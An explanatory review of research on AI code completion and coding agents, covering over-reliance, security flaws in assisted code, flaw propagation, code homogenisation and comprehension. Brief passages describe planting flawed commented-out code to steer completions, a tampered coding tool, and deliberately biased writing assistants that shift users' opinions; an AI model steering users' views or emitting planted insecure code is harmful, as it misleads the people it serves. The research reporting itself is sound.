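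Designers can also interrupt the habit of accepting suggestions with cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can take the easy option. For instance, people may have to decide on an answer before they see the AI's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which 199 people received AI advice. Forcing functions reduced over-reliance where explanations did not, but didn't eliminate it. They also made the system less pleasant to use and helped some people more than others.

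Such measures are hard to apply to code completion. If the programmer has to write a line before seeing the suggestion, the suggestion no longer saves any typing. Even a short delay adds up. A two-second wait before each of Nina's 60 acceptances would take her 120 seconds a day, more than twice the 56 seconds she gained. The Clover results also give little reason to think that waiting longer makes people check better.

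If the AI explains its suggestion, the programmer may rely on it even more, as the developer who trusted the tidy summary did. But *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make it easier to check the answer than to solve the problem alone. For example, a programmer could confirm in seconds a note that `average_price` fails when `prices` is empty, while a note that the function "handles edge cases" would only make the code sound safer.

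In theory, requiring programmers to explain why they are accepting code makes them look at it first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text to get past this requirement. An experiment can therefore show an average improvement even if some participants bypass the requirement.

Hutchison and colleagues suggest using attention checks as feedback, by telling students when they have accepted a planted mistake. This could give people practice at catching errors that are otherwise too rare to keep them alert. Planted mistakes do little harm in a classroom exercise, but in a working codebase the editor would have to remove every one that a programmer accepted, and programmers who knew about the checks might reasonably trust the tool less.

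*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues against interrupting every change equally and suggests reserving extra steps for cases such as large changes and changes with weak evidence that they work. An editor could let a programmer accept Liu's `else` branch with a single Tab, but ask for a test before inserting a twenty-line block.

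## How often do errors and security flaws get through?

A programmer who skims every suggestion can still end up with sound code if good tests catch the mistakes. The fairest way to judge oversight is therefore by the finished code.

### Why the model's own error rate isn't enough

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) recounts that Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios and found flaws in about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote. This is the source of the often-quoted figure that about 40% of Copilot's code is insecure, but the team built the scenarios around the most dangerous known kinds of security weakness. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reports that another team found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's answers to a set of ordinary programming exercises.

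Neither figure reflects what programmers do with the code. Sandoval and colleagues call this kind of test "autopilot" because nobody rejects or corrects the model's suggestions. A model that is wrong 40% of the time does no harm if programmers reject every flawed suggestion, but even a 5% error rate does harm if they accept the flawed code and would have made fewer mistakes alone.

Audits of published code come a little closer to measuring how many flaws get through. Fu and colleagues found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript snippets that Copilot had generated in public GitHub projects. Programmers had let all of these through, but without a comparison group that didn't use the tool, we don't know how many weaknesses the same people would have written unaided.

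### Two trials with early models

Two trials using versions of OpenAI's Codex compared programmers who had an AI assistant with programmers who didn't. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. Sandoval and colleagues (2022) found that the assistant had little effect on security.

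| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47, mostly students | 58 students |
| With the assistant | 33 | 29 |
| Task | Five short problems in Python, JavaScript and C | 11 functions for a shopping list in C |
| Time allowed | Two hours | Two weeks |
| Tool | Codex in a separate pane, with copy and paste | A less powerful Codex model, with ghost text |

In Perry's trial, 21% of people with the assistant wrote secure code for encrypting text, compared with 43% of those without it. The shares who wrote secure code were 3% and 21% for signing a message, and 12% and 29% for opening files from only one permitted folder. In a database task, 36% of those with the assistant left the code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters part of a database command as text and the program runs it. The paper's text gives 7% for the group without the assistant, but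 its results table classes 21% of that group's answers as insecure, so the real gap may be smaller.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant more tended to give less secure answers. On the folder task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. However, the control group had only 14 people, and when the researchers pooled the tasks and controlled for experience, the assistant's effect on security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

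Sandoval's team used a different statistical method, borrowed from drug trials, where researchers check that a side effect is no worse than a tolerable margin. They set the margin at 10% and concluded that the assisted students' rate of severe flaws per line was at most 10% higher than the unassisted students' rate. This result was statistically significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly missed significance for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06).

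Counting flaws per line makes the assistant look slightly better, because the assisted students wrote more lines. Their compiled functions had an average of 2.21 severe flaws each, compared with 2.09 for the other students. They also produced more functions that compiled, 204 compared with 139, so their code contained 56% more severe flaws in total (451 compared with 290), even though the rate per function was nearly the same.

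The team traced 36% of the flaws in the assisted students' code to suggestions, which supplied 34% of the lines. The suggestions therefore had about as many flaws per line as the code the students wrote themselves.

The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between the trials. In Perry's Python and JavaScript problems, security often depends on one choice, such as which library to use, and the insecure choice still works in a test. One participant asked for code to sign a message, added a missing import, wrote some tests and submitted the answer when they passed. In the shopping list task, the risk comes from handling memory, and students without the model already made about two severe flaws per function, so the model had less room to make things worse. Perry's C task showed no large difference in security either, but participants never pasted the assistant's answers directly on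 that task, partly because it often replied in the wrong language, so the result is weak support for this explanation.

The interface may matter too. Someone who describes a problem in a separate pane gets a whole answer and has no code of their own to compare it with. They may also search the web less, and some of Perry's other participants learned about a trap in the folder task that way. Sandoval's students saw ghost text of at most 64 tokens, or roughly 250 characters, inside a function they were already writing, which is much closer to a typing aid. The trials differed in task, interface, model and time limit, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

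### What newer trials and project records add

With newer models, people get more code to work, but the code is not clearly more secure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 professional developers to do two Java tasks. One was to connect securely to a server, and the other was to let an application read a Gmail inbox with the owner's permission. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running GPT-4o, and the other without AI.

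On the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers had working code with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it. None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, although the developers knew that reviewers would judge security. On the Gmail task, only two developers with Copilot and five without it said that their solution was insecure.

Copilot could often fix a problem when asked. The researchers reopened 38 of the saved chats and told Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code used an outdated connection standard or didn't specify one, and 42% of cases in which the code didn't verify the server's name. It did not fix several of the flaws in the Gmail task. Only two of the 44 developers had deliberately brought up security in their own requests.

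In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, mostly freelancers, build a small Python website with user accounts and lists of links. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers gave each working site one point for each of five security flaws it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant.

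| Share of working sites with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Running code hidden in users' text | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Accepting forged requests | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checks on input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

SQL injection was less common with AI here, though it seemed more common with AI in Perry's trial. The flaws that persisted are mostly missing protections. A site works without them, and apparently neither the developer nor the model adds them unless someone thinks to ask. Liu's rule of accepting a suggestion only when it matches the line the programmer had in mind doesn't catch these flaws, because both the suggestion and the imagined line lack the protection.

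GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these trials don't show how people fare with the models of late 2026. Records of real projects are more current, but they mostly cover agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that projects reverted commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 32% less often than human commits. Across three agents, a bug fix to the same file also came right after an AI commit less often than chance would predict. But *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports that AI-involved commits needed more follow-up changes than matched human code. These findings can both be true because a follow-up change isn't always a correction.

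*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) explains why comparisons between AI and human commits are unreliable. Developers can use AI, for example by accepting ghost text, without leaving any trace in the project's records, so a supposedly human commit may contain AI code. Reverts and bug fixes also reflect only the errors that somebody found, and a security flaw can stay hidden for years.

### How one flaw leads to another

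A completion model continues the pattern of the code around it, so a flaw near the cursor can make the same flaw more likely in the next suggestion. Suppose the programmer has already accepted the faulty `average_price` in the shop program and starts a similar method:

```python
    def average_price(self):
        return sum(self.prices) / len(self.prices)

    def average_weight(self):
        return sum(self.weights) / len(self.weights)
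```

The suggestion, on the last line, follows the file's style but crashes when the cart is empty. A programmer who was happy with the first method probably has exactly this line in mind for the second, so the suggestion passes Liu's test.

In Sandoval's logs, 24 of the assisted students had the same memory flaw in their code. For 17 of them, the flaw first appeared in a Codex suggestion. The other seven wrote it themselves first, and Codex then suggested it back to five of them.

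Code that doesn't run can also have this effect. Programmers often disable a few lines by turning them into a comment, which the computer ignores but the model still reads. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) placed flawed commented-out code near the cursor in 1,000 Python files and had Copilot and Cursor fill the gap, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Depending on the tool and model, flaws rose by an average of 21% to 25%, and by 58% in the worst case. In Copilot the effect was strongest when the comment came after the cursor, perhaps because of the fill-in-the-middle method. Of 6,403 popular Python projects the researchers checked, 85% had some commented-out code, and nearly half had some with a detectable flaw.

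Next edit suggestions also draw on the programmer's recent changes, so they can repeat insecure code from them. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests designed to provoke this problem, in which an open model carried an insecure pattern from the edit history into 33% of its suggestions. The rate in everyday work is probably lower. In the same team's survey of 385 people, 81% had noticed security problems in next edit suggestions, but only 12% explicitly checked for them.

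A model can also reproduce a bug that isn't in the surrounding code. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), Guo, Ye and colleagues gave seven models the code leading up to lines that had once contained a bug. The models produced an average of 149 buggy lines and 151 correct ones each, and 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the original mistake. The models may have reproduced these mistakes from their training data.

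Not every experiment finds that models copy flaws from code they are shown. *SoK* (2025) describes a test in which six models saw either a vulnerable function or its corrected version, drawn from 200 pairs, before writing code. Seeing the vulnerable version did not significantly increase the number of flaws in the code they wrote.

The difference may depend on how much the new code relies on the existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave current coding agents identical tasks and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. When agents wrote a web application alongside unrelated ones, the share of correct and secure results was only 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbouring applications than with none. But on 20 tasks inside real C and C++ projects, where the agents had to use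 the surrounding code, the share of secure results was 35.4 points lower when that code was insecure than when it was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also did worse.

Warning the agents not to copy bugs reduced the effect in the C and C++ projects but didn't remove it. Yet when asked to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. The experiment didn't include completion models, but these have less time and can't test their work, so there is little reason to expect them to do better. Secure neighbouring code raised the web applications' results by 4.4 points, so fixing one flaw may also improve later suggestions.

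Deliberate tampering with a model is a separate danger. Jost and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which professionals were more likely to write insecure code when using a tampered tool.

### What remains of 1,000 suggestions

A simple calculation shows how the model's errors and the programmer's checks combine. The numbers are illustrative. A programmer accepts 1,000 suggestions, 5% of them are wrong, and the programmer catches 80% of the wrong ones, either by reading them or in later testing. The number of errors left is

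1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 10

Now suppose that the model improves, the programmer starts paying less attention, and the amount of accepted code doubles:

| | Accepted | Wrong | Caught | Left in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 40 (80%) | 10 |
| Errors become rarer | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 16 (80%) | 4 |
| Attention also falls | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 10 (50%) | 10 |
| Volume also doubles | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 20 (50%) | 20 |

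The better model cuts the remaining errors from 10 to 4, but the drop in attention brings them back up to 10. Doubling the volume then raises them to 20, even though the model makes fewer than half as many mistakes per suggestion as before.

People tend to check a reliable tool less, and Copilot subscribers wrote more code, but nobody has measured all three changes together. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers are writing fewer comments per thousand lines in open-source AI projects on GitHub. They may be paying less attention, or the code may need fewer comments. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, suggests that programmers now leave security until code review. If so, a decline in review would matter more.

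The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If each uncaught error leads to an average of 0.2 more, and those lead to others at the same rate, the original 10 become 10 / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5.

The measure that matters is the difference between the number of errors programmers make with the assistant and the number they make without it. Ten errors with the assistant may still be fewer than the programmer would have made alone. In Sandoval's trial, the suggestions and the students' own lines were about equally flawed, so using the assistant did little to change the error rate.

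Programmers see only the errors they catch, not the last column of the table. The number caught falls from 40 in the first row to 10 in the third, so the tool seems four times as reliable even though the code is no better. Ten caught errors could be half of 20 or nearly all of 11. Telling which requires knowing how many errors there were to begin with. Hutchison and colleagues knew because they planted the errors themselves.

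## Do suggestions change what programmers write?

A typing aid changes how fast programmers write, not what they write. If AI suggestions were only a typing aid, similar programmers with and without them would produce much the same code, and it would be equally varied in both groups. Suggestions could change the code by introducing errors, but correct suggestions can change it too.

In the shop program, the cart holds a list of prices. Suppose the programmer has typed `def __init__(self):` and is still deciding how to store the contents when the editor suggests `self.prices = []`. That would work, but so would a dictionary that records each product's price and quantity, which would make it easier to remove a product later. The suggestion could affect the programmer's choice in four ways.

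When autocomplete suggests a list, a programmer with no strong preference will probably keep it, because accepting it takes one keystroke, while writing a dictionary instead takes thought and typing.

Reading a suggestion can also narrow what the programmer considers. Someone who sees a suggestion that uses a list may start planning around a list and never think of a dictionary. This can happen even if they reject the suggestion and type their own line, so a log of accepted suggestions wouldn't show it.

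The model is also more likely to suggest patterns that were common in its training data. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) proposes that this makes popular technologies more popular at the expense of niche ones.

Programmers may also end up with more code because suggestions save them typing. When a suggested block includes a check that nobody would have bothered to type, keeping the check takes no extra effort.

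Much of the research on these effects doesn't compare programmers with and without suggestions. Some studies measure only what models write without a programmer involved. Others track public code over the years, but the trends they find may have several causes.

### Names and style

Programmers join the words in a name with underscores, as in `average_price` (snake_case), or with capitals, as in `averagePrice` (camelCase). The program runs the same either way, so names are a good place to look for a tool's influence.

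Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, studied public GitHub projects in six languages. Among projects created in September 2025, they compared those whose commit messages mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek with those whose messages didn't.

| | Mentions an AI tool | No mention |
|---|---|---|
| Average function name, Python | 16.0 characters | 13.7 |
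| Average function name, Java | 14.5 characters | 11.8 |
| Average function name, Rust | 16.5 characters | 12.7 |
| Function names in snake_case, Python | 80% | 73% |
| Function names in camelCase, TypeScript | 74% | 61% |

In the projects that mentioned AI, names were longer on average in all six languages. Function names also followed each language's already dominant style more closely, so these projects weren't drifting toward one style across languages.

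Names have also become less varied. Tamura and Tsugawa described each project's names with 27 measurements and calculated how far apart pairs of projects were. Python projects created in the third quarter of 2025 were 19.7% closer together than those created in early 2023. Distances have also fallen recently in the other languages, though at different times. In five of the six languages, projects whose owners were close in GitHub's network of collaborators still had more similar names than those whose owners were further apart.

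The comparison of commit messages shows an association, and the fall in variety is a trend. A message may mention Copilot because the project is about Copilot, and many people use AI without mentioning it. People who mention it may also run different kinds of projects than people who don't.

*code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 22,074 GitHub projects linked to research papers. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The models the team tested tended to use snake_case and longer names more than people did, so the rise is in the direction one would expect if models were influencing the code. But some of the changes had begun before language models were in wide use.

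Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, comes closer to linking style with AI use. The data are 61,565 public submissions to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Many of these programs set a seed, a starting value that makes a program's random numbers come out the same each time. Nearly any value will do, and programmers have long liked 42, because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel. When ChatGPT appeared, about 42% of submissions with a seed used 42 at least once. By May 2026, 91.9% did. The share had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a month and then rose by about 1.2. (The paper's text gives 0.92 for the later rise, but its table lists that figure as an addition to the earlier trend.)

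Burtch then compared whole submissions within each competition, once by their wording and once with a model that represents what code is meant to do. The wording became more alike, but the approaches showed no significant change. Variable names and the code for loading and plotting data converged most, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge. The pattern held among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

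Burtch's explanation is that contestants tell the assistant which algorithm they want but accept the model's defaults for the seed and the names. Programmers seem to keep the decisions they care about, which is fairly reassuring for people who think of AI as a typing aid.

To connect this with AI use, Burtch scored how closely the comments in each submission resembled AI-written ones. After controlling for author and competition, submissions with the highest score were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than those with the lowest. Competitions with more AI use also had more similar wording and approaches, though the association was about half as strong for approaches. AI may therefore have some effect on approaches too. Kaggle contestants also have an unusually strong reason to differ from one another, since they win by beating everyone else.

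### Languages and libraries

A library is a package of ready-made code, and choosing one can commit a project to it for years. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an outside library, without naming one. NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. Other versions of the instruction produced similar preferences.

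The team also asked the models for the initial code for five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very fast. The models still used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language built for speed and memory safety. Their recommendations, when asked for a ranked list, were a weak guide to what they then wrote.

These were models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones behave differently. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports what Claude Code, running Claude Fable 5, picked in June 2026 when asked for features such as payments or caching in four small starter projects. (Amplifying sells this kind of test to the makers of such tools.) Some choices were unanimous, including Stripe for payments in all 21 cases. But the most common choice overall was to write the feature from scratch instead of using an outside product, at 21.4%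 of picks, up from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fable wrote its own cache 57% of the time, which Sonnet never did.

Popularity in the training data can't easily explain that change, because both models had learned about the popular caching products. The change suggests that a new model release could alter what many projects are built on at about the same time. In most categories, the product chosen most often also depended on the type of project, so the models weren't simply picking the same one every time.

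Both studies describe models, whereas evidence about programmers points the other way, if anything. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated which Python functions AI had written in 80 million commits by 200,000 developers, and compared the same developers at different levels of AI use. Using AI for 30% of functions was associated with 2.2% more libraries that were new to the developer and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries.

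The method wasn't designed to establish cause. For example, a developer who starts an unfamiliar project may need both new libraries and more help. The figures may also have changed. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites the same research as covering 170,000 developers and finding a 3.6% rise in code contributions, while the earlier version reported 2.4%.

Individual programmers can try new things while the group becomes more alike. If ten programmers each use a different library and an assistant leads them all to add NumPy, each has learned something new, but they now have more in common. However, Daniotti and colleagues found more combinations of libraries that nobody had used before, which counts against simple convergence.

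In an existing project, most of these choices have already been made. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that when agents added a new library, it was usually for testing or other development work. The choices a model tends to suggest therefore probably matter most at the start of a project.

### Reuse and duplication

Suppose the shop's invoice code also needs the average price. A programmer who remembers the existing method will call `cart.average_price()`. If a tool instead writes `sum(cart.prices) / len(cart.prices)`, the code will have two copies of the formula, and someone who later fixes the crash on an empty cart may fix only one.

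In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 617 pull requests to one Python project. They scored each pull request by the closest resemblance between a new function and an existing one. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Across a wider set of projects, reviewers responded no more negatively to agents' pull requests than to people's, so they may not have noticed the repetition. The redundancy result compares agents with people, and only in one project.

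In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 75 tasks, each with five successive requests on a real codebase, and tested eight pairings of a model with the software that operates it. The agents read 84% of the relevant existing code on the first request but only 35% on the fifth. They read nearly all of their own earlier code throughout, but of the parts they should have reused, the share they did reuse fell from 84% to 69%.

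After the first request, 13.8% of the task sequences contained a function that rewrote existing logic. After the fifth, 50.8% did, while the share of tests passed barely changed. That looks like rapid decay, but the measure is cumulative. If every request carried the same independent 13.8% risk, the expected share after five would be

1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵ ≈ 52%

So the rise to half doesn't by itself show that agents duplicate more as they go on. The falling reuse rates are better evidence of that.

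Established projects show no such buildup. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. By the 2026 versions, every project contained traces of coding agents. In the typical Java project, duplicated lines stayed between 6.2% and 6.4% of the code. In the typical Python project, they rose from 3.4% to 4.3%, then fell to 3.6%. Functions within a Java project became less alike by some measures, while the similarity of functions within Python projects did not change significantly.

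This trend has no comparison group, and old code dilutes it. The typical Java project grew by 6% to 7% a year, so most of its code in 2026 probably dates from before agents. Maintainers may also remove duplicates that would remain in a test environment.

None of these studies isolates code completion. A completion model is given only part of a project, so it may repeat a function that already exists elsewhere in the code. A programmer can reject the copy if they remember the original, but otherwise they have no reason to look for the original.

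### Length, comments and choice of solution

The most direct evidence about programmers comes from a small experiment. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) had 20 students, 19 of them postgraduates, do two Python tasks with Copilot's chat assistant and two without it. Nobody could search the web. In each condition, one task was to write an algorithm that met limits on time or memory, and the other was to design a small application, such as a calendar.

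When students had the assistant, their solutions to the algorithm tasks were 44.9% closer together, as measured by a model that represents what code does. Their solutions to the design tasks did not become significantly more alike. The students also spent less time generating ideas with the assistant, and one described "a pressure to just give up and ask for an answer".

The assistant also improved the answers, with raters judging 32 of 40 assisted solutions correct, compared with 18 of 40 unassisted ones. To keep failed attempts from adding variety, Saghi and colleagues compared only solutions that were at least partly correct. But 11 of the 29 unassisted solutions that met this standard were only partly correct, compared with 1 of 33 assisted ones. Some of the narrowing may therefore be because finished answers resemble each other more than half-finished ones do. Only two of the algorithm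 questions had enough solutions in both conditions to compare.

Assisted programs averaged 75 lines and unassisted ones 46. This supports the idea that programs get longer when text takes less effort to produce, but more than half of the unassisted solutions didn't run, and some were incomplete, which would make them shorter. The 228% rise in lines among Copilot subscribers also supports this idea, with similar doubts about what the extra lines contain. In the long-lived projects, by contrast, growth in lines of Java slowed slightly after agents were introduced.

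There is less evidence on comments. Marchezan and colleagues found that the share of comment lines in the typical Java project rose from 7.7% to 9.1% between 2021 and 2026, while in Python it hardly changed. They regard the share as fairly stable in both languages, and the figures again show only a trend.

Saghi's team had planned to leave ghost text on but switched it off after trial runs. It had often supplied a complete or nearly complete solution before participants had begun to think, and they complained that this constrained them. Students in the main experiment therefore saw a suggestion only when they asked for one, so the experiment did not test the feature that seemed most likely to pre-empt their thinking. However, the tasks were short enough for a completion to cover a whole solution, which is rarely possible in a large project.

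Students who came up with their own ideas and had the assistant write or check the code produced more varied solutions than those who let it come up with the ideas. The students chose how to work, so differences between them may explain the result, but Liu's habit of deciding first would put him in the group with more varied solutions.

### What happens when people write prose

Researchers have tested suggestions in ordinary writing more directly and with larger samples. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive text encourages predictable writing*, had 109 people write 12 image captions each on a keyboard whose word suggestions varied. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. Arnold and colleagues point out that the system is designed to suggest the most predictable words in context. A writer who might have typed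 "locomotive" may accept the suggestion "train" instead.

The captions got shorter, so making text easier to write doesn't always lead people to write more. A keyboard that suggests one word at a time saves effort on words people already planned to write, while an editor that suggests a whole block of code can add lines they hadn't planned.

People seem to sense this difference. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) cites earlier work in which writers took single words as predictions of what they were typing and phrases as suggestions about what to say. In an editor, the completion menu offers single names and ghost text often offers the equivalent of phrases, so presumably only the menu works purely as a typing aid.

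Suggestions can also influence opinions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant set up to argue one side. Independent judges then rated the posts. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. Their answers to a later survey also moved toward the assistant's side.

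A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with two preregistered experiments involving 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* includes the death penalty and voting by people with criminal convictions among the topics.

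Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Suggestions also changed people's views more than reading a ready-made argument did. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even when people did not accept the text. If that is right, it is the best evidence that reading a suggestion can be enough to change someone's views, and Liu's rule about what to accept would not protect against this.

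### Does this carry over to code?

The effect is likely to be weaker in code. A programmer can run a suggestion to see whether it works, which nobody can do with an opinion about the death penalty. Programmers also usually start with a task that limits the answer, and colleagues may review the result. The experimenters deliberately biased their writing assistants, while companies train completion models to match what the programmer is already doing.

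Suggestions that make code more uniform also do less harm than keyboard suggestions that lead everyone to the same opinion. If every Python programmer writes `average_price` instead of `avgPr`, the code is easier to read. When 92% of seeds are 42, the only loss is some variety in random numbers. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) found very similar programs in a class where more than 80% of students reused AI code with little or no change, and argues that this isn't necessarily a problem. The assignment had supplied a skeleton, so the programs would have been similar anyway.

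But many decisions in code depend more on judgment than on calculation. A shopping cart can store its prices in a list or use a dictionary of products and prices, and a test of the average price can pass either way. The difference appears months later, when a customer wants to remove one of two items with the same price and the list doesn't record which product is which. Programmers can use tests to reject a design that fails, but not to discover a better one they never considered.

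People may not notice what is missing, either. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), 73 people used the same AI tool on 73 different design problems and produced only about a dozen distinct designs. They felt strongly that the work was theirs and didn't see the resemblance. Delegating a whole design is very different from accepting a line of ghost text, but like a programmer at an editor, each person saw only their own result.

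The prose experiments therefore probably apply best to choices that the programmer hasn't made yet and that have several acceptable answers, and least to the rest of a half-typed line. Burtch's results fit this pattern, since names and seeds converged more than algorithms did. The algorithm tasks in Saghi's experiment fit less well, since those students converged on the central idea, perhaps because some had left that to the AI too.

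### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could adapt the biased writing assistant to code. They would need tasks that each have two good solutions, such as the list and the dictionary, that pass the same tests and that independent engineers rate as equally sound. They would then build two versions of a completion model, each biased toward a different solution, and randomly assign professional programmers to one version for each task. Another group would have only the ordinary completion menu.

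Comparing the two versions avoids a problem in most of the studies so far, because both groups get the same help with typing and can finish equally fast. Any difference in design therefore comes from the content of the suggestions. The researchers should count everyone who saw a suggestion, including those who rejected it. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other used a dictionary, they would need about 390 independent choices in each group, by a standard calculation, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

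Two more groups would help explain a difference. One group would see ghost text but have no key to accept it. If their designs still resembled those the model tended to suggest, reading the suggestions would be enough to cause the effect. The other group would write a sentence about their plan before any suggestion appeared. If that removed the effect, an editor could get most of the benefit by showing no suggestions until the programmer had started.

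The menu-only group would show whether suggestions make names more alike and code longer or more repetitive. A week later, everyone would get a request that is easy with one design and awkward with the other, such as removing a single product from the cart. This would measure how much extra work programmers face when they haven't considered the alternative design.

If programmers used dictionaries equally often with both versions, suggestions would be only a typing aid, at least for these decisions. A gap of ten percentage points would mean that the model's bias had determined the design in at least one task in ten.

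## Do programmers understand code they accepted rather than wrote?

Someone eventually has to change the code, which is easier for a programmer who remembers writing it than for one who has to work out what it does. For example, if the shop program crashes when a customer opens an empty cart, a programmer has to find the faulty line in `average_price` and decide what the average of no prices should be.

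If programmers understand accepted code less well than code they wrote, repairing or extending it may use up some of the time they saved by accepting it.

### How researchers measure comprehension

One way to test understanding is to plant faults in working code. An experimenter makes small changes, such as turning a plus into a minus, and records how many of them programmers find and how quickly. This works on any code and is easy to score, but someone who remembers the original can spot a change without understanding what the code does.

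Researchers can also ask programmers about their code. For *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write up to nine questions about the code each participant had just produced. Some were about where the program did a certain thing, and others were about why the participant had done it that way. Participants could look at their code while answering but couldn't use any other help.

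Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computing students three short tasks in C to do with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The students then answered ten questions from memory about the tasks and their solutions, and answered them again 48 hours later. The ChatGPT users had written better programs, but they scored 41% on the first recall test and 39% on the second, compared with 53% and 52% for the web search users. The gap hardly changed over the two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less at the start rather than forgotten faster.

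Asking people to change the code without help is the test of understanding closest to real work. But someone can fail it because they don't understand the code or because they lack the skill to write the change.

The easiest way to measure whether programmers understand code they accepted is to ask them to rate their own understanding. These ratings are most useful when researchers can compare them with test results.

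### One method written, one generated, one unseen

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared code people had written themselves with code they had produced using AI. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. The experiment used three small Java tasks, each requiring a single method: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice.

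Each participant wrote one method alone and produced another with a chat assistant. For the third task, they read only the description. They learned which condition applied only after reading each description, so they had no reason to read some more carefully than others. Their solutions had to pass a set of tests before they could move on. Nobody had told them that a comprehension test would follow.

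The experimenter then planted four faults in each participant's two methods and five in a prepared solution to the third task. The changed code still compiled, and participants had to find the faults by reading.

| | Written alone | Produced with the assistant | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | none |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
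| Time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

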